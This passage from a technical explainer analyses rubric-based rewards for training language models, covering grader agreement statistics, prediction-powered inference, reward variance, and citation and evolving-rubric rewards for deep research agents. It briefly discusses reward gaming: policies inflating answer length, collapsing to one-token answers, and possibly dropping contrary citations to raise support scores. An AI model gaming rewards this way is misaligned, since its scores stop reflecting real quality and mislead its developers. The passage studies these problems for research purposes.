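If one partner writes the roof rubric, the model learns that partner's tolerance for risk. Larger datasets are biased too. *ResearchQA* draws on the 20 most-cited journals and conferences in each field, so it reflects what established researchers consider worth summarising. Its questions cover 75 fields, but its annotators came from only 8, and about half the annotators worked in natural language processing. In *RubricHub* and *ConRub-Med*, commercial models write the criteria, so models trained on those criteria learn the commercial developers' idea of a good medical answer. Criteria that three models agree on can still be wrong, because all three can make the same mistake.

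Commercial interests matter too. Gunjal and colleagues work at Scale AI, which sells human-made training data. Their finding that human-written criteria did no better than model-written ones doesn't obviously help that business, though it does make good reference answers look valuable. None of the five datasets in the table comes from a company that specializes in selling such data. *RubricHub* was led by researchers at the carmaker Li Auto, and several of Goel's colleagues work for Meta. Zhu, Xia and colleagues are at Tsinghua University and the financial technology company Ant Group. *ResearchQA* comes from the University of Pennsylvania, and Ranasinghe and colleagues are at Los Alamos National Laboratory.

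A rubric written from one reference answer can also turn that answer's choices into requirements. One of the research goals in Goel and colleagues' dataset is to find a way to improve the documentation that AI models read before they use software tools. The criteria require the plan to use trial and error, and to decide when to stop revising by comparing successive versions. Both requirements appear to come from the published solution, and a sound plan that worked differently would lose two of its ten points. Experts rated 84 per cent of the criteria necessary, so on average one or two in every ten were not.

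A reference answer can also score poorly on its own rubric. Under a strict grader, Goel and colleagues' reference plans met only 24 per cent of the criteria, even though the model that wrote them had seen both the paper and the criteria. The researchers say the model's summaries were vague and left out important details. When they trained a small policy to imitate those plans, its score fell from 12.0 to 3.4 per cent.

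A partner's reference memo on the roof might discuss only the discovery date and omit the contractor's email, and a rubric based on it would have the same two gaps. Asking three models for criteria might not help, because *ConRub-Med*'s rule would still exclude the email if only two of them listed it. A second reference memo, from a lawyer who disagrees with the partner, would be more likely to reveal both gaps.

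## Agreement with experts, and what it does and does not validate

A rubric for the roof memo is only useful if a grader applies it correctly. Developers usually check this by having experts mark some of the same outputs and counting how often the verdicts match. Suppose a lawyer and a grader each judge 20 roof memos on five criteria, which gives 100 pairs of verdicts:

| | Lawyer: met | Lawyer: unmet |
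|---|---|---|
| Grader: met | 65 | 15 |
| Grader: unmet | 5 | 15 |

The grader and the lawyer agree on 80 of 100 verdicts, so the grader's accuracy is 80 per cent. That is only 10 points better than a program that answered "met" every time, which would agree with the lawyer on 70.

F1 measures how well the grader finds one kind of verdict. For unmet criteria, its precision is 15/20 = 0.75, the share of its "unmet" verdicts that the lawyer shares. Its recall is 15/30 = 0.5, the share of the lawyer's "unmet" verdicts that it finds. F1 combines the two:

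$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.6$$

The program that always answers "met" scores 0 on this measure. But if we calculate F1 for the "met" verdicts instead, the grader in the table gets 0.87. F1 figures from two papers are therefore comparable only if both papers calculate F1 for the same verdict.

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance. The lawyer says "met" 70 per cent of the time and the grader 80 per cent. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would still agree on "met" 56 per cent of the time and on "unmet" 6 per cent, or 62 per cent in total. Kappa is the share of the remaining distance that the grader covers:

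$$\kappa = \frac{0.80 - 0.62}{1 - 0.62} \approx 0.47$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a program that always answers "met". *LexRubric* (2026), a benchmark of open-ended legal tasks, uses both raw agreement and kappa to compare its grader with experts.

### When experts disagree

*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) had two investment bankers independently judge AI systems' work on 24 banking tasks. The bankers gave the same verdict on 92.1 per cent of 2,464 criteria, with a kappa of 0.82, and a senior reviewer settled their disagreements. Because 66.3 per cent of the final verdicts were "met", the researchers compare graders by F1 on the unmet criteria.

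A grader that copied one of these bankers exactly would agree with the other only 92.1 per cent of the time. Suppose every criterion has one right verdict and the bankers make independent mistakes equally often. Each would then be wrong about 4 per cent of the time, since 2 × 0.04 × 0.96 is about 0.08. A perfect grader would therefore agree with either banker only about 96 per cent of the time, so comparing a grader with one banker can't show whether it is more than 96 per cent accurate. High agreement between experts doesn't prove them right, because they may have learned the same mistaken rule.

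Some criteria have no single right verdict. Suppose a criterion requires the roof memo to deal adequately with the contractor's email, and one memo discusses the email in two sentences. Eight of ten lawyers might find both "met" and "unmet" reasonable but tick "met" because the form allows only one answer. A grader that ticks "unmet" then looks wrong, although those eight lawyers would have accepted its verdict.

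Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, tested how much this matters when choosing a grader by having five commercial models rate text for toxicity. The model with the best agreement on the usual measures performed 34 per cent worse than the one they chose after allowing for several reasonable verdicts. Rating toxicity is very different from grading legal advice, but their remedy of letting experts tick every verdict they consider reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option, would work for both. A developer can also rewrite the criterion to ask whether the memo says what effect the email has on the time limit, which leaves less room for two answers.

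### Correcting machine grades with a small expert sample

A developer who wants to know how often a policy's memos meet a rubric can ask lawyers to mark a few, which gives an unbiased but uncertain answer, or have a grader mark thousands, which gives a precise answer that may be biased. Prediction-powered inference combines the two. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives its simplest form for yes-or-no verdicts:

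$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j)$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of the grader's verdicts in the large set that are "met". The sum runs over the $m$ cases that both the grader and an expert have judged. $\hat{Y}_j$ is the grader's verdict and $Y_j$ is the expert's, each 1 for met and 0 for unmet.

In the table above, the grader marks "met" 80 times and the lawyer 70, so the grader's rate is 10 percentage points too high. If the grader gives 10,000 further verdicts and 78 per cent are "met", the corrected estimate is 68 per cent. This estimate is unbiased however lenient the grader is, as long as the lawyer's sample is drawn at random from the same kind of memos.

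Machine grades can save little expert time. With the paper's variance formula, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 8.6 points, against 9.0 from the lawyer's 100 verdicts alone. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) expresses such gains as an effective sample size, the number of expert verdicts that would give the same precision without a grader. Here the effective sample size is about 110, so 10,000 machine grades add only as much precision as about ten more verdicts from the lawyer. A grader that made five errors in the 100, four of them too generous, would raise the effective sample size to about 410.

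Giving a weak grader less weight can increase the effective sample size. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) multiplies the machine verdicts by a tuning parameter, and the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed value. In this example, a value of about 0.56 would raise the effective sample from 110 to about 131. According to *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Dorner and colleagues have proved that a grader no stronger than the model it grades can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

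Developers can also choose more carefully which outputs the experts mark. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) divides the data into groups and samples each separately, which can narrow the margin of error substantially. For the roof memos, the groups could be the criteria. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) uses the model's stated confidence to decide which items people should label.

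Guerdan and colleagues warn that the correction is only as reliable as the human verdicts it uses, and they doubt verdicts that come from forced choices. The correction also adjusts an average and leaves individual verdicts unchanged, so a developer can use it to compare a policy before and after training, with a new expert sample each time, but not to fix the reward that GRPO gives to a particular memo.

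### From agreement to better training

Even if a grader agrees with experts, its scores may not track quality, and even if they do, training on them may not improve quality. Developers often rely on both inferences when they argue for their graders.

A specification gap remains even when a grader applies every criterion as a lawyer would, and its effect can be large. Mahmoud and colleagues found that graders without a rubric usually preferred the original model to one trained with a strong rubric grader.

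Even with a complete rubric, high agreement can hide errors that matter. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria worth one point each. Answer A meets the first eight, and answer B meets the first seven. A lenient grader wrongly credits both answers with the last two criteria. A selective grader wrongly credits only B with them, perhaps because B sounds more confident. The selective grader is right on 18 of the 20 judgments and the lenient grader on 16, but only the selective grader scores B above A.

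| | Score for A | Score for B | Correct verdicts | Kappa | F1 on unmet criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 8 | 7 | | | |
| Lenient grader | 10 | 9 | 16 of 20 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| Selective grader | 8 | 9 | 18 of 20 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

The selective grader scores better on all three measures but ranks the answers in the wrong order. If A and B formed a GRPO group, the experts' scores would give advantages of +1 to A and −1 to B. The lenient grader would give the same advantages, while the selective grader would reverse them and train the policy to write more like B. However, the lenient grader awards the last two points whether or not an answer meets the criteria for them, so it would not train the policy to meet those criteria.

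Random errors are a milder problem. *Checking the Checkers* shows that if errors depend only on whether the output deserves credit, they shrink the average difference in reward between good and bad outputs by a factor of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

where $\rho^+$ is the rate of false credit and $\rho^-$ the rate of false rejection. The grader in the opening table gives false credit on 15 of 30 unmet criteria and wrongly rejects 5 of 70 met ones, so $J$ is about 0.43. The average signal would be weaker but would still point the right way. In one experiment that the review describes, a policy reached 72.0 per cent on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40 per cent of questions were reversed, compared with 75.9 per cent without errors. A different model collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, so this tolerance is not universal.

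### Reward variance and tests of reward models

A grader can also put every answer in the right order and still teach slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain this with reward variance, the variance of the scores that a grader gives to a policy's own answers to one prompt:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x, y)\right]$$

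A grader that ranks roof memos perfectly but scores them all between 0.80 and 0.81 has 100 per cent accuracy and a tiny reward variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of that variance, so cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold.

They tested the idea on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, using a high-quality reward model in place of human judgment. Five learned reward models ranked pairs of the policy's own answers correctly 59 to 66 per cent of the time. A sixth reward ranked every pair correctly but had much lower variance, and it improved the policy more slowly than the less accurate models. After one pass through the data, the correlation with true improvement was 0.83 for reward variance and −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's own answers. An average of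 variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

The negative figure partly reflects the design, since the researchers built the perfectly accurate reward to have low variance. Speed is also not the only consideration. They found that long training on an imperfect reward can eventually lower true quality, and accurate rewards are usually harder to exploit. Their main experiments used an algorithm that, unlike GRPO, doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. Narrow gaps between rewards should therefore matter less under GRPO, unless the noise is as large as the gaps.

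Research on ordinary reward models gives more support for using accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures with results after training and found accuracy among the best predictors. Scores on its full set of tests had a correlation of 0.77 with those results, and a reward model's worst performance may have been more informative than its average. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found that higher accuracy tended to go with better results when reward models picked the best of 32 answers, but models with similar accuracy could give quite different results.

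Scores on *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predict how well a reward model picks the best answer. Its usefulness for training is harder to predict, and also depends on whether the reward model and the policy come from the same family of models. Razin and colleagues likewise found that the best reward model varied from one policy to another. Accuracy is therefore a reasonable way to discard bad graders, but a poor way to choose between good ones without testing them on the policy being trained.

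### Rubric graders on medical, legal and financial tasks

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, by Plesner and colleagues, tests the same question on professional work. They screened 52 models as graders of a policy's answers to hard HealthBench questions. Agreement with Claude Opus 4.6 ranged from 50.9 to 95.5 per cent, excluding one model that almost never gave a verdict. They used 12 of the graders to train Qwen3 policies with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on the medical questions. They also trained the largest policy on legal and financial tasks from PRBench, a set of professional questions with expert rubrics.

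A reference panel of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 judged both the graders' verdicts and the trained policies. This table shows the results on a mixture of hard and ordinary medical questions, with F1 calculated for "met" verdicts:

| Grader used in training | F1 against the panel | Score of 8B policy | Score of 1.7B policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| GPT oss 20B | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.26 |
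| GPT oss 120B | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.71 | 0.46 | Not available |
| Ministral 14B | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Mistral 4 Small | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| LFM2 24B | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.03 |
| No training | | 0.33 | 0.29 |

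The best large policy was trained on scores from Grok 4.20, although seven other graders had a higher F1. The Qwen3 8B grader matched Gemma 4 26B on F1, yet policies trained on its scores ended far below where they started, and the researchers could not explain why. With the smallest policy, only three of the eleven graders gave better results than no training on this mixture, though nine did on the hard questions alone.

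Agreement mattered even less in finance. Five graders had F1 scores from 0.66 to 0.77, and the policies trained with each of them all scored 0.45, up from 0.23 without training. GPT oss 120B had an F1 of 0.76, but the policy trained with it scored only 0.38. In law, the policies trained with each of seven graders scored between 0.37 and 0.43, compared with 0.30 without training.

Plesner and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in policy scores each statistic explained. When they excluded the Qwen3 8B grader, which had respectable agreement but very poor results, accuracy explained about 65 per cent of what the choice of grader explained. When they included it and looked only at the largest policy, F1 explained about 7 per cent, so this one grader removed most of the statistic's predictive value.

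The differences in cost are much clearer. Grading 1,000 medical answers cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B and $0.08 with GPT oss 20B. At those rates, grading a run of 96,000 answers would cost about $12,800 with Claude and $43 with Gemma. On average, policies trained with Gemma 4 26B scored within 0.01 of the best policy in each comparison. But the researchers picked that grader after seeing the results, and they never trained a policy with a panel member, so they can't say how much, if at all, spending the extra $12,700 would have improved the policy.

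The panel is also not a group of experts. Its members agreed unanimously on only 81.5 per cent of 454 criteria. Two people experienced with rubrics checked 50 of Claude's verdicts and found no errors, but the true error rate could still be nearly 6 per cent. The same panel measured agreement and scored the policies, so any bias its members share would affect both.

Longer answers may account for some of the gains. During training on PRBench, the average answer grew from roughly 2,000 tokens to about 4,900. By the end, the 5,000-token limit cut off between 35 and 96 per cent of answers. When the smallest policy trained with LFM2 24B on medical questions, its answers instead shrank from 808 tokens to about one token.

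LFM2 24B's medical verdicts were barely related to the panel's, and it was a poor grader in finance too, but the financial policy trained with it still rose from 0.23 to 0.34. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result in mathematics. Random rewards raised an older Qwen model's test score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards, while Llama and OLMo models often gained nothing. Some of the improvement in the professional tasks may therefore come from Qwen models improving with almost any reward. A run with random rewards, or a policy from another model family, would help separate this effect from what the policies learned from the graders.

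Plesner and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They used one training setup without controlled repeats, measured agreement on fixed answers rather than on each trained policy's answers, and ran no dedicated test for reward hacking. Their results are good evidence that a developer should try cheap graders before paying for expensive ones. They provide little evidence about whether lawyers or doctors would prefer the trained policies' answers.

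### A validation protocol

A developer who wants that evidence for the roof memo could take 30 legal tasks and collect eight new memos on each from the policy it is about to train. The check would then have five parts:

1. **Fresh outputs.** The memos must come from the current policy, because a grader's errors depend on what it reads. In one study that *Checking the Checkers* reviews, a grader working without reference answers correctly rejected 68 per cent of wrong answers from weak models but only 17 per cent from strong ones.
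2. **Blind experts.** Two lawyers mark every memo without knowing which model wrote it or how the grader scored it. They apply the rubric, then rank the eight memos by which they would rather send to the client. A memo that scores well on the rubric but ranks low overall points to a specification gap.
3. **Agreement by criterion.** The developer reports false credit and false rejection separately for each criterion, next to the lawyers' agreement with each other. An average of 90 per cent could hide a grader that is wrong half the time about the limitation period.
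4. **Ranking within groups.** For each task, the developer calculates GRPO advantages from the grader's scores and from the lawyers' scores, and correlates the two. In the example with ten criteria, the correlation is +1 for the lenient grader and −1 for the selective one. The developer also counts ties.
5. **Repetition during training.** The developer repeats the exercise on new memos partway through and at the end, mixing in some from the untrained policy.

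If each lawyer spends 20 minutes on a memo, one round takes 160 hours, or $24,000 at $150 an hour. Daily rounds would be too expensive, but a developer could run three during a long training run and use cheaper signals, such as a sudden change in length, to decide when to run them. If the grader's scores keep rising but the lawyers no longer prefer the newer memos, the developer should stop training and return to an earlier version of the policy.

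## Document research: support, coverage and synthesis

Before writing the roof memo, a lawyer may want to know how courts have counted the time limit in similar cases. She could ask a deep research agent, a language model that searches for documents, reads them and writes a long report with citations. Like the memo, the report has no answer key. It is still a good first test of proxy rewards, because each citation points to a text that a grader can read. Its quality has at least four parts:

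| Part of quality | Question | What a machine can check |
|---|---|---|
| Support | Does the cited source back up the sentence? | A model compares the sentence with the cited passage |
| Coverage | Does the report include the important material? | A model works through a list, if someone already knows what is important |
| Source quality | Are the sources good enough for the claims? | A program checks the publisher and date, or a model judges the type of evidence |
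| Synthesis | Do the sources add up to an answer to the question? | A model can find the conclusion, but judging it may take an expert |

### From a cited sentence to a score

Suppose a sentence in the report says that in 2019 the appeal court counted the six years from discovery because a routine inspection would not have found the leak, and cites a passage from the ruling. The citation reward in *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) would score this sentence in several steps.

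A program first splits the report into claims and notes which passages each one cites. It checks that the policy retrieved those passages, which catches invented sources. A grader reads each claim beside the cited text and rates the support as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0), and the text as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0). If the ruling counts from discovery but never mentions the inspection in the claim, the claim gets 0.5 for support and 1 for relevance. The F1 formula combines these into 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1), or about 0.67. A claim with no citation scores 0 if the grader thinks it needs one and 1 otherwise.

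The reward for the whole report is

$$R_{\text{cite}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{format}}$$

where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average over all claims and $R_{\text{format}}$ is the share of citations that point to a passage the policy retrieved. Suppose the report has two other claims, one that needs a citation but lacks it and one that needs none. The average is (0.67 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.56, and the reward is 0.73. The second term is generous. A report in which every claim cites a real but irrelevant passage still earns 0.4.

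The criteria for support can also be lenient. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses the same weights, and its instructions let the grader call a statement fully supported if the passage backs most of its information. A statement can get partial support even if the passage contradicts a small part of it. In a legal report, that contradiction might be writing "discovery" where the ruling says "handover".

A citation's relevance seems harder to grade than its factual support for a claim. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) presents 624 pairs of claims and citations, some with deliberate errors, and people reviewed every label. The reviewers settled 263 hard cases in which model graders disagreed about relevance and 115 in which they disagreed about factual support. The paper also cites a comparison of 14 models in which factual support fell by about 42 per cent as tool calls rose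 from 2 to 150. An agent that does more research may therefore need more checking.

### What a perfect support score leaves out

A report can get full marks for support by accurately citing a source that no lawyer would rely on, such as a roofing company's blog claiming that courts always count the limitation period from discovery. A developer could accept only court databases, but this would also exclude good textbooks.

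A report can also miss the decisive document. Suppose the appeal court reversed its position in May 2026 and the agent never found the new ruling. Every sentence about the 2019 case could be true and properly cited, and the company would still get the wrong advice. Checking the citations would not reveal the problem, because the missing ruling is not among them.

The citation reward can encourage a policy to leave out conflicting sources, because it joins all the passages that a claim cites before the grader reads them. If a sentence says that time runs from discovery and cites both the 2019 ruling and the 2026 one, the grader may rate it as only partially supported. Deleting the contrary citation could then raise the score. A sentence that says the two rulings conflict would also get full marks, but it would score no higher than the one that omits the contrary ruling.

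Shao and colleagues scored several aspects of report quality separately in GeneticDiseasesQA, a set of 47 questions about 24 disease-causing gene variants. Medical experts had agreed on the key facts beforehand. A grader checks whether a model's report states those facts, whether the sources support its cited claims, whether it cites the type of evidence the question asks for, and whether at least one statement relates several sources to each other. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro with search found more of the experts' facts than the paper's own model, DR Tulu, but DR Tulu was competitive on the other three measures.

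Two of these checks are weak. When only a source's title is available, the grader is instructed to accept the claim if the title suggests the paper is relevant. The synthesis check would pass a report that notes the conflict between two rulings and then follows the wrong one.

### DR Tulu's evolving rubrics

Rubrics can reward coverage, but a model that writes them from memory can't write a criterion that requires a ruling it has never seen. It also tends to write vague criteria, such as "discusses recent rulings", which a report can satisfy by inventing a ruling. Shao and colleagues had a model with a search tool classify criteria by whether they stated a specific fact. Only 22 per cent of those written from memory did, compared with 56 per cent of those written after a search.

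A rubric fixed before training also can't cover everything the policy will do. In a small experiment with one question, the researchers asked for a survey of a field of AI research, and some answers contained irrelevant Python code. The rubric did not discourage this because none of its criteria mentioned code.

DR Tulu has 8 billion parameters and started from the model Qwen3-8B. It first imitated about 16,000 examples, mostly written by GPT-5, and then trained with GRPO on about 9,000 questions that call for long answers. For most questions, the rubric changes as follows:

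1. Before training, a program searches for the question, and a model writes the first criteria from the results. These stay in place throughout.
2. The policy researches the question eight times and writes eight reports.
3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the material each search found and the current criteria. It proposes up to five new criteria, which either reward a strength that the rubric misses or penalize a fault such as copying sources word for word.
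4. GPT-4.1 mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on every criterion. The rubric score is the weighted sum divided by the positive weights. Smaller rewards cover citations, format and searching at least three times, and GRPO updates the policy.
5. The program drops any added criterion on which all eight reports score the same. It keeps the five with the largest standard deviations.

The model that writes the criteria has more information than the policy had during any single attempt. If one of eight reports on the roof question cites the May 2026 ruling, GPT-4.1 can add a criterion about it, and the other seven reports lose points. But the criteria will not mention the ruling if no search finds it.

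Pruning favours criteria that divide the reports evenly, which may not be the most important ones. A criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that a single report meets has a standard deviation of 0.33. Five criteria about minor points could therefore displace the one about the decisive ruling after a single update. GPT-4.1 could propose that criterion again the next time the question comes up, but only if a report includes the ruling again.

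This table shows DR Tulu's scores on four benchmarks. SQAv2 asks for summaries of scientific literature, and DeepResearchBench covers general research.

| System | SQAv2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with search | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| After imitation | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| After reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |
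| OpenAI Deep Research | 79.6 | 53.8 | 79.2 | 46.9 |

After training, DR Tulu averaged 65.6 across four benchmarks, slightly above the 64.9 of OpenAI's product, at about a thousandth of the cost per question. Its lead comes entirely from SQAv2, since OpenAI's product scored higher on the other three benchmarks. Half of the SQAv2 score measures citations, and DR Tulu cites exact passages, whereas OpenAI's product gives only links. Citations also account for about 11 of the 16 points that DR Tulu gained on SQAv2 during reinforcement learning.

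The evolving criteria raised scores by up to 2 points over a fixed rubric based on search results, and the gap grew as training went on. Both beat random rewards, so the gains aren't just Qwen models improving with any reward. In a shorter test of fixed rubrics, the average score rose from 54.7 before training to 56.7 with criteria written after a search and 55.6 with criteria written from memory. In both cases, nearly all the improvement was on SQAv2.

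Support also needed its own reward for part of the run. The researchers turned off the citation reward after 650 steps because it had stopped helping and slowed training. After citation quality dropped, they turned it back on from step 3,350 until training ended at step 4,000. The choice of model for writing the criteria and grading the reports mattered less. After 1,000 steps, the policy averaged 58.3 when Qwen3-8B did both jobs, compared with 59.6 when the GPT-4.1 models did them.

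### Researching a question before writing its rubric

DR-Rubric does much more research before training starts. In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), an agent investigates each question in up to ten rounds of search. It then writes a report for the person who will grade the answers, covering the necessary facts, the main disagreements and the mistakes models are likely to make. A model turns the report into equally weighted yes-or-no criteria, and the reward is the share of criteria that an answer meets.

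The training set has only 1,000 questions, drawn from research, science, medicine and long-form writing. All the versions below started from the same 8-billion-parameter model:

| Source of the criteria | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 69.9 | 39.4 | 50.8 |
| The original datasets | 73.2 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5 after research | 73.7 | 43.0 | 54.0 |
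| Gemini after research | 71.7 | 41.5 | 57.3 |
| The policy itself, third round | 72.4 | 39.5 | 55.8 |

GPT-5's criteria beat those that came with the datasets by half a point or less on the two research benchmarks. Changing only the number of test questions moved one model's ResearchQA score between 70.4 and 72.6, so a gap that small means little. The comparison also lacks a version in which GPT-5 writes criteria without searching, so it can't show how much searching helped. DR Tulu's shorter test measured this more directly and found a gain of about one point.

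Mei and colleagues stress that their models beat DR Tulu with far less training data. In their test, DR Tulu scored 67.1 on ResearchQA and 35.5 on DeepResearchBench, below the 75.7 and 45.4 reported in its own paper. They gave every model a fixed collection of saved documents instead of live search, so DR Tulu was using tools it was not trained with. When they tested one of their own models with live search, its score fell from 72.6 to 65.8 on ResearchQA and from 39.9 to 31.7 on DeepResearchBench. Both drops are larger than any of the models' gains from training.

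Criteria based on research can still be wrong. When the policy wrote its own criteria, one for a question about stroke prevention rewarded answers that recommended overlapping warfarin with a newer anticoagulant, contrary to standard practice. The next round's criteria corrected the error.

Repeating the process eventually made performance worse. With a 30-billion-parameter model, the average reward rose from 0.50 in the third round to 0.66 in the fourth, while the average score on three search benchmarks fell from 51.1 to 22.7. The share of answers with rewards of zero or almost one had already risen from 5 to 20 per cent in the third round. Mei and colleagues propose stopping when that share passes 15 per cent or doubles, whichever threshold is higher.

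Criteria also affected how the models searched. On a question about childhood tuberculosis in Nigeria, a model trained on its own criteria limited its search to addresses ending in .gov, .org or .edu. It scored 0.75, compared with 0.46 for the model trained on the datasets' criteria. Filtering by address is a crude test of source quality, because anyone can register a .org address.

### Where research agents fail

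*ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built at Scale AI with criteria written entirely by people. It has 101 requests in nine areas, from consumer questions to history, and 2,593 criteria with weights from −5 to +5. One person drafted each request and its rubric, a second worked through revisions with the first, and a third reviewed the result. This took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per request. The rubric writers were "experts" in designing tasks and had strong scientific or technical backgrounds, but they weren't necessarily specialists in the subject of the request.

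Nine people marked 303 reports to test three model graders. With yes-or-no verdicts, the graders' agreement with the human marks was between 0.72 and 0.76 on macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the different verdicts. Adding "partially satisfied" as a third verdict lowered agreement to between 0.53 and 0.57. Part of the drop is unavoidable, since three options leave more room to disagree and macro F1 counts a near miss as a complete miss, but it is still a reason for caution about DR Tulu's half marks.

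The wording of the criteria also affected agreement. Adding short examples raised it by one to four points. Having a language model expand the criteria lowered agreement by about 20 points, probably because the expansion changed what the criteria required.

Gemini's research agent met 67.7 per cent of the weighted criteria, OpenAI's 66.4 and Perplexity's 56.6, counting partial credit. These are 2025 products, so the kinds of failure are more useful now than the ranking. Between 45 and 50 per cent of failures concerned synthesis or implicit requirements, meaning points that an informed reader would expect although the request doesn't mention them. A roof report that never considers whether the contractor's email affects the time limit would fail in this way. However, this figure is a share of all failures, and implicit requirements are among the most common criteria in the benchmark, so they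 would produce many failures even if agents met them fairly often.

Sharma and colleagues also report that Gemini's agent gave 111 citations with 81 per cent accuracy, while Perplexity's gave 31 with 90 per cent. Gemini's agent therefore gave about 90 correct citations and 21 wrong ones, while Perplexity's gave about 28 correct and 3 wrong. A reward for accuracy alone would favour Perplexity's agent, even if Gemini's had found the decisive document.

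### Questions with a hidden short answer

Developers can avoid grading reports by building research tasks backwards from a known fact. For example, they might start with the year a judge retired and ask for that year, describing the judge only as the one who decided a school's case against the builder of its sports hall. The agent has to find the case, identify the judge and look up the year, but a program can check the answer instantly.

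A correct year doesn't prove that the agent did the research, since it may have guessed or confused two judges who retired in the same year. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) therefore splits the question into separate statements and rewards the agent for naming the hidden case and judge, citing pages that support each statement, and connecting the statements to the final answer. Coverage can be checked here because whoever built the question knows every fact it needs, whereas nobody has a full list of the facts needed for an ordinary research question.

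Skill at finding short answers seems to carry over poorly to writing reports. In Shao and colleagues' tests, Search-R1 and ASearcher, two 7-billion-parameter agents trained mainly on short answers, averaged 14.9 and 10.3 on the four report benchmarks. An untrained Qwen3-8B given the results of one search averaged 36.5. Mei and colleagues also found no benefit on ResearchQA, where Search-R1 scored 63.1 and the untrained Qwen2.5-7B scored 65.5.

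These comparisons exaggerate the problem somewhat. The short-answer agents gave no citations, so they got no credit for half of the SQAv2 score. Some also wrote very short answers. WebThinker, a larger agent, averaged only 92 words on SQAv2. A fixed procedure for producing reports raised its average score across the four benchmarks from 28.9 to 50.2, so it could evidently gather more material than it usually wrote down.

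DR Tulu ran a fairer test in its imitation stage, changing the training examples but keeping the same starting model. Removing the long reports made the model much worse at writing reports, while removing the short answers had little effect on its reports. Reinforcement learning on long reports alone raised the model's average on three short-answer tests from 58.0 to 61.3. Most of that gain came from a test of navigating websites, and scores on simple factual questions barely changed.

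## Legal, financial and other written deliverables

A research report succeeds when the reader knows what the sources say. Much professional work has to do more, because a client or manager will sign the contract, set a price from the valuation or present the slides. A deliverable is fit for purpose if the recipient can use it as they intended, without redoing it first or coming to harm.

Fitness for purpose is different from correctness (whether the statements and sums are right) and polish (whether the document reads and looks good). A valuation of a whole company can be free of errors and well laid out but useless to a shareholder who needs a price for her 10 per cent stake. A two-line email with a spelling mistake can be exactly what a client needs if it tells him to file his claim today. Polish is a tempting proxy for the other two because all three usually go together in a professional's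 work, but a language model can produce polished documents that are neither correct nor fit for purpose.

### A contract with one clause missing

Suppose the company with the leaking roof owns a second warehouse with a similar fault. The limitation period for that claim ends in August 2026, and the company would rather negotiate than sue. It needs a standstill agreement, in which both sides agree that time spent negotiating doesn't count towards the limitation period. A model drafts nine excellent clauses on matters such as inspections, confidentiality and costs, but omits the one that suspends the limitation period. Every sentence is correct, but the draft is worse than no draft at all, because the company believes it is protected, negotiates until October and loses a claim it would otherwise have filed in July.

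Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for the clause that stops the clock and 5 for each of the other nine, or 55 in total:

| Draft | Additive score |
|---|---|
| Nine excellent clauses, but the clock keeps running | 45/55 ≈ 0.82 |
| Stops the clock, names the parties and states the governing law | 20/55 ≈ 0.36 |

GRPO would reinforce the dangerous draft over the short one that protects the client. The missing clause would need a weight above 35 to reverse that order. A veto would also work, but someone has to know in advance which clauses need one, and that depends on the client's situation. If the company had three years left to sue, the same omission would do little harm.

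### PRBench and ProfBench

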